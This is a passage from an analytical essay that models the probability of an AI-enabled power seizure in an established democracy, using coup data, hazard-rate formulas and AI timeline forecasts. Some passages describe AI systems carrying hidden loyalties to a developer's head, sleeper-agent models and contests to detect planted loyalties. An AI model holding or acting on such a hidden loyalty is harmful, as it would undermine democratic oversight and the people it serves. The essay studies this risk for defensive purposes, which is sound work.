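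METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, has criticised the model for depending too much on a few uncertain parameters. The original version relied on METR's data on *time horizons*, which measure the difficulty of the coding tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that one parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier, could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The August update reduced this dependence by adding forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which is reassuring about when the window might open but doesn't test how long it would last. METR's simpler model doesn't test this either, because it doesn't cover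 the transition to superintelligence.

A second simulation measures speed differently. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how much progress software improvements alone could produce once AI fully automates AI research. They gave about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress, at recent rates, within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. The result depends on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. In a comment on the paper, one of its authors agreed that the uncertainty about those limits is much wider than the range used in the simulation. A wider range would put more probability on very large accelerations.

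Davidson and Houlden's central result could easily halve the reference window. If the transition needs four years of progress at the recent pace, and AI compresses three of those years into one, it takes two calendar years. An earlier forecast by Davidson comes closer to the reference value, at about four years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. However, the 20% starting point has little to do with whether a leader still needs an army.

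Based on the forecasts, a gap of two years between capability milestones is as plausible as four. The forecasts don't justify a narrow range for the transition window, because none of them estimates when safeguards will be ready.

### How length changes the probability

With the other reference inputs fixed, windows of two, four and eight years give probabilities of 1.4%, 2.8% and 5.4%, so each doubling of the window almost doubles the probability. The *elasticity* of the probability measures this more exactly. It is the percentage change in P for a 1% change in the window's length, T. Since H is proportional to T, a small change in T changes H by H/T per year, and

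elasticity = (dP/dT) × (T/P) = H × exp(−H) / (1 − exp(−H)) = H / (exp(H) − 1)

| Cumulative hazard H | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| 0.028 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.31 |

Lengthening the window by 10% raises the probability by nearly 10% in the reference case, but by only about 3% at H = 2, where all three inputs are at the top of their ranges. The same percentage increase in the baseline or the multiplier has the same effect, because all three inputs enter H in the same way.

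Most analysts will be unsure how long the window will last, and using only their middle estimate can underestimate the probability of a seizure. Suppose the window is equally likely to last one year or sixteen, and the middle estimate is the geometric mean, four years. The probability is 0.7% for a one-year window and 10.6% for a sixteen-year window. The average is 5.6%, about twice the result for four years, and 94% of it comes from the sixteen-year window.

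At low hazards, the probability depends mainly on the average window length, which is 8.5 years in this example. A fixed window of 8.5 years would give 5.8%. The true average probability is slightly lower because probability rises more slowly as H grows. At high hazards, this slowing matters more than the chance of a long window. With a baseline of 0.5% and a multiplier of 50, a four-year window gives 63%, but an equal chance of a one-year or a sixteen-year window gives only 60%.

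A smoother distribution has a smaller effect. If the window's length follows a *lognormal distribution* (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of four years and a 90% chance of falling between two and eight years, the average probability is 3.0%. Widening that interval to one to sixteen years raises it to 3.8%.

The estimate can depend heavily on how long the slowest transitions last, as Lifland's forecast shows. His adjusted figures put 30% on less than one year, 30% on one to three years and 40% on more than three. If the window is the time from an automated coder to superintelligence, and the three groups last six months, two years and eight years, the average probability is 2.7%, with about four fifths of it coming from the slowest group. If those slow transitions last fifteen years instead of eight, the average rises to 4.5%, even though Lifland's two published percentages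 stay the same.

Brendan Halstead, another of the model's developers, limited this tail in the August update, when he first gave his own forecast. Because automated hardware research could prevent very slow transitions, he capped the simulated time between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts. Each simulation had an equal chance of a two-year, five-year or ten-year cap or no cap. Applied to a sixteen-year window in the reference case, these caps would lower the average probability from 10.6% to 5.5%. He also imposed a six-month minimum in a quarter of the simulations to allow for unknown bottlenecks, but this has little effect here because a six-month window contributes only 0.35%. In this calculation, the chance that the transition takes ten years matters more than the chance that it takes only months, which AI forecasters often debate.

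### Calendar time and progress time

All of these results assume that risk accumulates with each calendar year. Suppose instead that it accumulates with each step of AI progress. Let the transition require G units of progress, let g be the number of units completed per year, and let each unit carry a hazard of λ. The transition then lasts G/g years and the yearly hazard is λg, so

H = λg × G/g = λG

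The speed of progress does not change the probability, which is 2.8% whether the transition takes two years or eight, because a faster transition packs the same opportunities into less time. In terms of the original formula, a window half as long comes with a multiplier twice as large.

A simple way to cover both assumptions is to let H grow with the length raised to some power a:

H = 0.028 × (T/4)ᵃ

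Calendar time corresponds to a = 1 and progress time to a = 0. In an intermediate case, a = ½, H grows with the square root of the window's length.

| Window | Calendar time (a = 1) | Intermediate (a = ½) | Progress time (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 2 years | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 4 years | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 5.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| 16 years | 10.6% | 5.4% | 2.8% |

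Long windows matter much less in the intermediate case. The result ranges only from 2.0% to 3.9% across the reference range of two to eight years, and the uncertain window, with equal chances of lasting one or sixteen years, gives 3.4% instead of 5.6%.

Measuring the window in AI progress rather than calendar time suits seizures that depend on control of the technology. An executive who wants to plant a hidden loyalty gets a new chance with each generation of models, so a transition of ten generations gives ten chances whether it takes two years or eight. Similarly, when a leader could replace the army with AI depends mainly on how quickly AI improves. AI could also do much of the planning, which would remove some of the delays human plotters face.

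Other opportunities for a power seizure depend on scheduled events. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, and a disputed result is an obvious opportunity. A four-year window includes one presidential election and an eight-year window includes two, but a two-year window has only an even chance of including one. Executive coups also tend to be slow because the ruler has to fill courts and agencies as posts become vacant. Venezuela's democracy, for example, took decades to disappear. AI could shorten parts of this process, but it could not bring forward an election date fixed by law.

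In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that humans who think at ordinary speed would limit social change even if AI systems thought a hundred times faster. But he expected society to change much faster than it does today, because people would be getting constant advice from those systems. This supports a value of a between the two extremes, though not the square root in particular. If half the reference hazard followed the calendar and half followed AI progress, windows of two to eight years would give 2.1% to 4.1%, almost the same range as the square root gives.

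Courts and legislatures complicate the argument because they also protect against power seizures. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that if everything accelerated equally, history would follow the same course, only faster. In practice, technology would accelerate while people and institutional schedules mostly would not. They compare a tenfold acceleration to a century in which technology advanced as it did from 1925 to 2025 but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Decisions would suffer because people would have less time to understand each development.

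For power seizure, this means a court might take as long as before to rule on an illegal order while the leader's AI systems carried it out within hours. Each unit of progress would then be more dangerous in a fast transition than in a slow one, and *a* would be negative. With *a* = −½, a two-year window gives 3.9% and an eight-year window gives 2.0%, which reverses the intermediate results. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help the defenders significantly too, but still think that human brains and institutional schedules would hold back good decisions.

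Whether *a* is positive or negative matters for policy. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If this lengthened the window from four to fourteen years and changed nothing else, the probability would rise from 2.8% to 9.3% under the calendar-time formula. Yet Kokotajlo supports the delay partly because he thinks it would make power less concentrated, as other companies and countries would have time to catch up and developers would have to disclose how they train their models. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) similarly expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power more than one that also involves chip production and wider industry. The multiplier would have to fall from 10 to just under 3 for the longer window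 to be no riskier than the original.

An analyst who uses the calendar-time formula to judge a proposed slowdown therefore also needs to ask how the slowdown changes the yearly hazard. When the window length is uncertain and there is no deliberate change in policy, an intermediate value of a seems more reasonable than either extreme, because some routes to power depend on new technology and others on elections and appointments. The reference case keeps a = 1 for simplicity, so it probably overstates how much window length matters.

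## The multiplier for AI

There is less evidence for the multiplier than for the baseline or the window. Analysts can use coup records to estimate the baseline and forecasts of AI progress to estimate the window, but no country has yet been through a transition to advanced AI. They therefore have to choose the multiplier by judgement, and can use history only to show what a given choice implies.

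Using a single multiplier assumes *proportional hazards*, meaning that AI raises the hazard by the same factor whatever its starting level. A country that was ten times as risky as its neighbour before AI remains so during the window. Treisman's survival model treats income the same way, since doubling it lowers the hazard by the same fraction in every country. With the reference baseline and window, multipliers of 2, 10 and 50 give probabilities of 0.6%, 2.8% and 13.1%. AI accounts for 50%, 90% and 98% of the hazard respectively.

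A multiplier of 10 raises the yearly hazard from 0.07% to 0.7%, still below the 1.2–2.2% a year at which democracies of all kinds have broken down this century. A multiplier of 50 raises it to 3.5%, which is also the share of country-years with a successful coup in the worldwide data that Baker and colleagues used. Choosing 50 therefore means assuming that AI would make an old, rich democracy as prone to power seizure as the average country since 1950 has been to successful coups.

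### Attempts and success

For coups, the hazard is the product of two quantities, the yearly rate of attempts (a) and the probability that an attempt succeeds (s). If a′ and s′ are their values during the AI transition, then

multiplier = (a′ / a) × (s′ / s)

No success rate can exceed 100%, so the second factor cannot exceed 1/s. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, checked the events in 14 earlier datasets against news reports and counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* counts 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts from 1945 to early 2026, a success rate of 54%. If AI made every attempt succeed and changed nothing else, it would therefore roughly double the hazard.

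Certain success is a generous assumption, because even among attempts with broad popular participation, Baker and colleagues recorded 11 failures in 82 cases. The ceiling also varies with the sample. Only a third of European attempts succeeded, which would allow a factor of three, but Europe had just 12 attempts in sixty years. Worldwide, 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, which would allow a factor of only 1.5. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) puts the total since 1950 at more than 490, and Powell and Thyne warned in August 2026 that substantial revisions to their list were coming. Only enormous revisions would change the argument, because a ceiling of ten requires a success rate of 10%.

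The definition of success matters more. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, while a power seizure in the reference case has to last. The coups they count as successful include the 2005 coup in Mauritania, whose leaders later held elections and barred members of the military from running. If only half of the seven-day successes led to lasting control, the success rate would be about 25% and AI could raise it at most fourfold. Counting the Cline Center's 281 listed conspiracies as failed attempts would also lower the success rate, to 41%, and raise the ceiling on AI's multiplier to about 2.5.

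Neither correction covers takeovers by leaders already in office. Powell and Thyne removed 52 events in which a chief executive seized extra power, because their definition requires an attempt to unseat the executive. Their success rate therefore applies to only one of the two routes in the definition of power seizure. By Treisman's count, incumbents now end more democracies than coups do. If only one in ten leaders who tried to dismantle the checks on their office succeeded, AI could in principle make successful takeovers of this kind ten times as frequent without any increase in attempts.

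For coups, though, most of a large multiplier has to come from more attempts or new kinds of attempt. Even if the success rate doubles, a multiplier of 10 requires five times as many attempts, and a multiplier of 50 requires 25 times as many. At a success rate of one half, the reference baseline corresponds to one attempt in about 700 years. If every attempt succeeded, a multiplier of 10 would correspond to one attempt in about 140 years, and a multiplier of 50 to one in 29 years.

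An increase of that size is less far-fetched than it sounds, because plotters choose when to act. In the model that Baker and colleagues built, a person joins a coup if

p × b > (1 − p) × k

where p is the chance of success, b the benefit of succeeding and k the cost of failing. If the benefit and the cost are equal, nobody joins unless the chance exceeds one half. Suppose that a plot in a stable democracy has a 5% chance today and that AI would raise it to 60%. People who would never have tried now have a reason to, and the historical record would show this as a jump in attempts, even though what changed was the chance of success. The recorded success rate of about one half describes attempts that plotters thought worth making. It does not describe what would happen if somebody tried to overthrow the Danish government tomorrow.

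Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power in 1962 and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. An army of loyal machines would have removed that obstacle, and other politicians in his position would have known in advance that they would not face it.

Baker and colleagues' estimates are consistent with deterrence preventing many coups. Coup attempts have become rarer over the decades while their success rate has stayed fairly stable, and income, regime age and democracy seem to reduce attempts much more clearly than success. However, the estimates for success use only country-years with an attempt, which are scarce in rich democracies. The model also assumes that an attempt occurs whenever the prize is attractive, whatever the odds, so any deterrent effect of poor odds would appear as a lack of interest in the prize. The model therefore cannot show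 whether rich democracies have few coups because few people want one or because few people expect one to work.

AI might make some routes harder. A government with better surveillance could stop more coups before they start, which would protect the incumbent from officers but also make it easier for the incumbent to seize power. The overall multiplier is the average of the multipliers for each route, weighted by each route's share of the baseline. If coups and executive takeovers each made up half of the baseline, and AI halved the hazard of coups but multiplied the hazard of executive takeovers by 19.5, the overall multiplier would be 10, but an analyst who considered only coups would conclude that AI lowers the risk.

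### The multipliers implied by Davidson's figures

Davidson's guesses for the United States, 10% over thirty years with AI and about 2% without it, provide another way to calculate a multiplier. He did not derive them from a hazard rate, so the calculation shows only what they would imply in this model.

The first step is to convert both probabilities into cumulative hazards:

- without AI, −ln(1 − 0.02) = 0.0202, or 0.067% a year
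- with AI, −ln(1 − 0.10) = 0.1054
- the difference, which AI adds, is 0.0852

If AI's effect is confined to a window of w years, it adds 0.0852/w to the hazard in each of them. Dividing by the baseline and adding 1 gives the multiplier:

multiplier = 1 + 0.0852 / (0.000673 × w) ≈ 1 + 126.5 / w

| Years over which AI's extra risk falls | Implied multiplier | Yearly hazard in those years | Probability if the same multiplier is applied to four years |
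|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 0.35% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 14 | 0.92% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 33 | 2.2% | 8.4% |
| 1 | 127 | 8.6% | 29% |

All four rows agree with Davidson's 10%. For a given baseline, a headline probability fixes only (multiplier − 1) × window, so a multiplier means little without its window. The last column shows the result of taking a multiplier from one window and using it with another. Someone who reads Davidson as implying "about five times the normal risk" and applies that to a four-year transition gets 1.4%. The opposite mistake, applying a multiplier of 33 to the full thirty years, gives 48%.

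The 2.8% in the reference case could likewise come from a multiplier of 40 for one year or 5 for eight years. The appropriate response differs between the two, because a safeguard that takes two years to introduce would be too late in the first case but could still prevent three quarters of the risk in the second.

If the extra risk falls within four years, the length of the reference window, the implied multiplier is 33. That is more than three times the reference value, but it is sensitive to the assumptions. If Davidson had put the risk without AI at 3% instead of 2%, the multiplier would be 19, and at 1% it would be 72. If his 10% excludes the risk without AI, the multiplier is 40. If powerful AI has only an even chance of arriving within the thirty years, the risk given arrival is about 18% and the multiplier is 67, which is above the reference range.

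The yearly hazard that AI adds varies much less than the multiplier. With a four-year window, it is 2.4% for a background risk of 1%, 2.1% for 2% and 1.9% for 3%. Davidson's statement therefore gives a much tighter estimate of the risk AI adds than of the factor by which it multiplies the background risk.

Davidson also gave the Future of Life Institute a list of signs that an AI-enabled coup was becoming more likely. They include how far the leading developers are ahead of everyone else in capability, how much of the government and armed forces AI runs, how strong the guardrails on those systems are, and how much of their use Congress and the courts can see. These signs could help an analyst decide whether a country has entered the window, or whether its multiplier should be higher than another country's. Davidson did not weight them, and he introduced the list by saying he doubted he had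 "an amazing answer".

### Multiplying and adding

An analyst can instead add a separate hazard for AI. If d is the yearly hazard that comes only from AI, then during the window

hazard = baseline + d

For one country with a known baseline, the two forms are interchangeable, because adding a hazard d is the same as multiplying the baseline by 1 + d/baseline. On the reference baseline, a multiplier of 10 equals an added hazard of 0.63% a year. The two forms give different results when the baseline is uncertain or when the analyst applies the same adjustment to another country. The table gives four-year probabilities for the smallest rate Przeworski has proposed and for rates across the reference range.

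| Baseline per year | Without AI | Multiplier of 10 | Multiplier of 50 | Added hazard of 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00006% (Przeworski) | 0.0002% | 0.002% | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.07% | 0.28% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% | 3.0% |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 18% | 63% | 3.9% |

With Przeworski's rate, even a multiplier of 50 gives a probability of only about 1 in 9,000. The multiplier would have to be about 9,000 to reach the 2% that the added hazard gives. If AI multiplies the historical rate, someone convinced that old democracies are nearly immune has no reason to worry about an AI-enabled seizure. That belief hardly affects the result if AI adds a separate hazard, so most of the dispute about baselines and priors stops mattering.

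A multiplier makes sense for AI that strengthens the routes to power people already use, because its effect should then scale with the existing risk. Forethought expects exclusive access to advanced AI to help with political strategy, propaganda and finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. All of these are more useful in a country whose leader is already weakening the courts than in one where nobody is trying to.

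Adding to the historical rate, rather than multiplying it, suits routes with no precedent, and secret loyalties are the clearest example. In Davidson's account, AI systems with a hidden loyalty to the head of the company that developed them build that loyalty into the military equipment they design. The person who ends up in control may have no rank, party or popular following. Powell and Thyne's definition limits coups to the military and other elites within the state apparatus, so their data would not include a seizure led by a company. The historical rate for this route is therefore zero by definition, and multiplying it still gives zero.

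A country's democratic record might offer little protection against AI systems with hidden loyalties. Davidson describes a possible future in which the United States sells India AI systems that secretly serve American interests. India's risk would then depend on who built its systems and whether anyone could inspect them. Free elections and independent courts would still help indirectly if they led to better inspection, so the added hazard is related to the baseline, but much more loosely than a multiplier implies.

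The weakness of the additive form is that d has no historical anchor, and the 0.5% is only an illustrative assumption. Breaking such a number into steps can make it easier to criticise. For instance, a 20% chance that the head of a leading developer tries to plant a loyalty during the window, a 50% chance that nobody detects it and a 20% chance that it then leads to a successful seizure multiply to 2% over four years, or about 0.5% a year. Each step is still a guess, though evidence could eventually bear on some of them. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. Davidson proposes contests in which one team hides a loyalty in a model and another tries to find it, and the results would help estimate the chance that a loyalty goes undetected. Experiments can't settle the first step, because it depends on the intentions of a handful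 of people.

Both kinds of route probably matter, and a model can include both:

hazard = baseline × multiplier + d

With the reference baseline, a multiplier of 5 combined with an added hazard of 0.35% a year gives 2.8%, the same as the reference case. Across the range of baselines, this mixture gives 1.6% to 10.8%, compared with 0.4% to 18% for a multiplier of 10 alone. The mixture seems to describe an established democracy with its own AI industry better than a multiplier or an added hazard alone. The reference case still uses only a multiplier because that is simpler, but it probably understates the risk when the baseline is very low.

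### Choosing the baseline and multiplier together

The reference ranges allow any baseline to be paired with any multiplier, but the reason a country is safe affects how much AI can change its risk. 80,000 Hours observes that mature democracies almost never have coups, and that AI could let a small group seize power without help from other people. If mature democracies are safe largely because soldiers and officials would refuse to take part, AI would remove their main protection.

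In a simple model, the baseline is the yearly rate at which someone would seize power if enough others cooperated, times the chance that enough of them do. If AI replaces these helpers completely, that chance becomes 1. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Country | Would-be seizures per year | Chance of cooperation | Baseline | Hazard with AI helpers | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile democracy | 2% | 50% | 1% | 2% | 2 |
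| Established democracy | 0.7% | 10% | 0.07% | 0.7% | 10 |
| Very safe democracy | 0.7% | 1% | 0.007% | 0.7% | 100 |

The fragile democracy still has the highest risk, but it is now three times the established democracy's risk instead of fourteen times. The very safe democracy is no longer safer than the established one, because its advantage consisted of people's willingness to refuse. In this model, low baselines go with high multipliers, so treating the two as independent exaggerates the spread of results. If any baseline in the reference ranges can go with any multiplier, the four-year risk runs from 0.08% (0.01% a year with a multiplier of 2) to 63% (0.5% a year with a multiplier of 50). Pairing the low baseline with the high multiplier gives 2.0%, and pairing the high baseline with the low multiplier gives 3.9%.

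Refusal to take part in a coup is one source of safety. Another may be that politicians in rich democracies don't want to seize power, because they expect to win a later election and would live comfortably if they lost. AI that replaces soldiers would not directly change those incentives, so a country protected by them would keep a low baseline without acquiring a high multiplier. Nobody has measured how much each source contributes to the safety of old democracies, and the coup data cannot separate them because both lead to an absence of attempts.

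The dependence can also run the other way. In Davidson's simplest scenario, a president demands that a new robot army obey him personally and dismisses the officers who object, and Congress is already devoted to him. These weak constraints raise the baseline and also make it easier to deploy loyal AI. His example is DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, which met resistance when it tried to dismiss officials, partly because the state still had to function. If AI had been able to do the officials' work, that resistance would have been less effective.

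This matters for the higher American baseline of about 0.25% a year, which raises the reference result to nearly 10% if the multiplier stays at 10. In the simple model above, the multiplier does stay at 10 if the baseline rose because more people would now seize power given the chance. But if it rose because officials and soldiers have become less likely to refuse, with the chance of cooperation going from 10% to about 36%, AI would have less refusal left to remove. The multiplier would then fall to 2.8, and the four-year probability would remain 2.8%.

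## How the hazard rises and whether it falls again

In the reference case, the hazard jumps to ten times its baseline on the first day of the window and drops back on the last. Real armies and ministries would probably take years to adopt AI, and the danger might not end on schedule. Both points affect the result because the cumulative hazard H is the area under the *hazard curve*, the graph of the hazard over time. If m(t) is the multiplier at time t, then

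H = baseline × ∫ m(t) dt = baseline × average multiplier × years

### The shape of the rise

Suppose the multiplier starts at 1 and reaches 10 after four years. If it rises in a straight line, its average is (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. If it rises exponentially, growing by the same percentage each month, then m(t) = 10^(t/4) and its average is (10 − 1)/ln 10 = 3.9. The exponential average is lower because the multiplier has reached only 3.2 by the halfway point.

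| Rise | Average multiplier | H over four years | Probability | Share of H in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate step | 10 | 0.0280 | 2.8% | 25% |
| Straight line | 5.5 | 0.0154 | 1.5% | 40% |
| Exponential | 3.9 | 0.0109 | 1.1% | 49% |

A gradual rise therefore lowers the total risk and moves it later. Safeguards that arrived a year early could remove at most a quarter of the risk if the hazard rises in a step, but nearly half if it rises exponentially. The shape of the rise matters more when the multiplier is large. With a final multiplier of 50, the probability is 13.1% for a step, 6.9% for a linear rise and 3.4% for an exponential rise.

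Davidson's "phase shift", the point at which a leader no longer needs any human soldiers or officials, would suggest that the hazard rises in a step. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post, instead expects power to concentrate along a continuum as AI becomes more capable. Armies also buy equipment in batches, and Davidson told AXRP that robots replacing soldiers one for one is a simplification. He expects hundreds of different AI systems to control different pieces of equipment, which would make it harder for anyone to gain control of them all at once.

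Gradual automation can still produce a sudden rise in the hazard. If a tenth of the armed forces, loyal to the plotter, is enough for a coup, the hazard could jump while most of the force is still outside the plotter's control. A compromise is to assume that the hazard rises in a straight line over two years, then stays at the full multiplier for two more. This gives 2.1%, which seems a better guess than either the step or the exponential.

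An analyst also needs to decide whether "a multiplier of 10" is a peak or an average over the window. The table treats it as a peak. If it is an average, all three shapes give 2.8%, but the multiplier has to peak at 19 if it rises in a straight line and at about 37 if it rises exponentially. The multipliers that the previous section derived from Davidson's 10% are already averages, so reducing them for a gradual rise would be a mistake.

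### Thirty years instead of four

A longer horizon includes the years after the window. Suppose the horizon is thirty years and the window opens after five and closes after nine. The first five years contribute 5 × 0.0007 = 0.0035 to H, and the window contributes 0.028 if the hazard steps up as soon as it opens. The contribution of the remaining 21 years depends on how the hazard changes once the window closes.

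| Hazard after the window | H in the last 21 years | Total H | Thirty-year probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to zero | 0 | 0.0315 | 3.1% |
| Returns to the baseline | 21 × 0.0007 = 0.0147 | 0.0462 | 4.5% |
| Stays at ten times the baseline | 21 × 0.007 = 0.1470 | 0.1785 | 16% |

The exit matters much more than the entry here. Replacing the step with an exponential rise lowers the three results to 1.4%, 2.9% and 15%, each by less than two percentage points, while changing the exit moves the result by as much as 13 points. If the hazard stays raised, more than four fifths of H comes from the years after the window, which the four-year calculation leaves out. The size of this effect depends on the horizon. Over ten years, with one year left after the window, the three exits give 3.1%, 3.2% and 3.8%.

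The hazard might also fall slowly. If the part above the baseline halves every two years after the window closes, the thirty-year probability is 6.2%. If it halves every five years, the probability is 8.5%, almost twice what it would be if the hazard returned to the baseline immediately.

The window's opening date affects the probability only if the hazard does not return to the baseline when the window closes. If it does return, the probability stays at 4.5% whether the window opens after five years or fifteen, because all four years of the window still fall within the horizon. If the hazard falls to zero instead, the later opening raises the probability from 3.1% to 3.8%, because there are more years at the baseline hazard before the window. If the hazard stays raised, the later opening lowers the probability from 16% to 11%.

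Over much longer periods, the chance of a seizure depends on whether the hazard falls again, and how fast. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a hazard curve to study human extinction and equally permanent catastrophes. They show that a civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the total area under its curve is finite, so its hazard has to fall towards zero. The same mathematics applies to the risk of a power seizure in one state. At a constant 0.07% a year, the chance of a seizure reaches 50% after about 990 years, and at 0.7% after about 99. A slow decline may not be enough either, because a hazard that falls in proportion to 1/t still has an infinite area under its curve.

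If the hazard falls to zero after the window, a state that goes through the AI transition never accumulates a total hazard above 0.0315. A state that never has a transition accumulates that much in 45 years at the baseline rate. Over any period longer than 45 years, the state that went through the dangerous transition is therefore less likely to have suffered a power seizure.

### Why the danger might end

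Davidson expects the danger to pass because of AI systems that maintain a balance of power. He told the Future of Life Institute that these systems would act like a whole population that never sought power or helped anyone undermine democracy. He proposes, for example, letting one company's AI control a military robot while a second company's AI can shut it down, so that a plotter would have to corrupt two separately trained systems.

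Even Davidson does not argue that the hazard falls to exactly zero. He thinks people should remain able to change the rules their AI systems follow, so a majority could still vote to end democracy. A constitutional change of this kind need not count as a power seizure, but an elected leader could use such a majority to dismantle the checks on the office. A very low hazard is therefore easier to defend than zero.

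MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how such an arrangement could last. A state would train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it the power to do so, and store copies in several places. The state could later reload the original to check that newer systems still followed the same goals as they learned and changed. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. The Effective Altruism Forum page *Duration of the time of perils* records a similar argument by the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects advanced technology to make stable policies possible and the world to move between situations until it reaches a stable one. Neither argument shows that the stable situation will be democratic or will arrive within four years.

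Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason for the hazard to fall. As a society grows richer, extra consumption matters less to it and it has more to lose, so it spends more on safety. In their model, risk can rise and later fall, even though each new technology is more dangerous than the last. This argument is weaker for power seizure than for human extinction. Almost nobody benefits from extinction, but the people who decide how much to spend on safeguards against a seizure may include those the safeguards are meant to restrain.

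### Why it might persist or return

Safeguards can fail after they are introduced. 80,000 Hours warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove protections that become inconvenient. Suppose safeguards bring the hazard back to the baseline when the window closes, but each year they have a 2% chance of failing permanently, which would return the hazard to ten times the baseline. The thirty-year probability then rises from 4.5% to 6.7%.

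The hazard may not return to its old baseline, because that baseline reflects institutions that depend on human labour. In an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar doubted that checks and balances that evolved at human speed would carry over to AI speed. If AI has replaced soldiers and officials, a slowdown in AI progress does not restore their ability to refuse orders. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of being at a certain level of technology from the risk of developing new technology. The danger should fade as change slows if it comes from the upheaval of rapid change, but if it comes from having armies that obey whoever controls their software, it lasts until someone makes those armies safe.

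New technology could also create new danger. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is high now but will soon become very low. He objects that if powerful technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology should make the future more dangerous. Defenders of the hypothesis must explain why people will learn to manage technology so much better, and Thorstad finds the appeals to growing wisdom and wealth unconvincing. He sets aside the argument that AI could end the danger by placing civilisation under a single entity able to manage such risks. That would not solve the problem of power seizure, since whoever controlled the entity would control everyone else.

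The state in the reference case could face a second window if a new developer gained a large lead or a later generation of AI made the old safeguards useless. A second four-year window with the same multiplier would raise the thirty-year probability from 4.5% to 6.9%.

Other states can face the same danger later. Davidson describes a scenario in which the United States avoids a power seizure, China develops similarly powerful AI a few years later, and Xi Jinping uses it to secure his rule permanently. Refusing to sell advanced AI to autocracies might only delay the danger, because China could eventually build its own and sell it to them. A model of one country leaves out such cases, so a global estimate needs a separate window for each state.

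These arguments make an immediate fall to zero hard to defend, but the hazard would stay at ten times the baseline for 21 years only if nearly every attempt at protection failed. A return to the baseline is a reasonable middle assumption, though probably a little optimistic. An analyst who gave the fall to zero a 50% chance, the return to the baseline 30% and the permanently raised hazard 20% would get an estimate of 6.2%. More than half of that would come from the raised hazard, even though it is the least likely of the three.

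### When the seizure itself ends the count

Once a power seizure has happened in a state, the calculation counts no further risk there, although people still have to live under the new regime. An observer who saw no further attempts for decades might conclude that the danger had passed, even though an earlier attempt had succeeded.

AI could make the new regime unusually hard to remove. 80,000 Hours points out that strikes lose their force when people have no valuable labour to withhold, and that AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death. MacAskill adds that a regime could secure its future in stages. A government confident of holding power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty years, then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

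His argument depends on the risk of losing power shrinking from one stage to the next. If each stage carries a 10% risk, the regime has a 59% chance of surviving the first five stages, a total of 310 years, and will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each time, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. Similarly, a democracy has a chance of avoiding a power seizure forever only if its hazard falls fast enough for the total to stay finite.

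If every seizure lasts until the end of the thirty years, the expected time under a seized government is about 0.7 years when the hazard falls to zero and 2.2 years when it stays raised. This is a threefold difference, compared with a fivefold difference in the probability of a seizure, because many of the additional seizures happen late in the period and so add fewer years. Counting years instead of seizures matters little if the regime is expected to last for centuries, since an early seizure and a late one would then do nearly the same harm.

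### The chance that no window opens

All of these results assume that a window opens. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why it might not. There may be a low limit to how good AI can get at skills such as persuasion and research, or automated AI research may speed up progress only slightly, leaving no developer with a lasting lead. Existing institutions might respond well enough without special measures. Would-be plotters might also distrust their own AI systems and hesitate to rely on them for a coup.

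Without a window, the baseline applies for all thirty years and the probability is 1 − exp(−0.021), or 2.1%. If the window has an 80% chance of opening and the hazard returns to the baseline afterwards, the total is

0.8 × 4.5% + 0.2 × 2.1% = 4.0%

The 80% is another illustrative assumption. The 4.5% is a *conditional* probability, which applies only if the window opens, while the 4.0% is *unconditional* because it includes the possibility that the window does not open. The difference is small here, but it grows when the window is unlikely to open or the hazard stays raised afterwards. If the window has a 20% chance of opening and the hazard then stays raised, the conditional probability is still 16%, while the unconditional probability is 4.9%.

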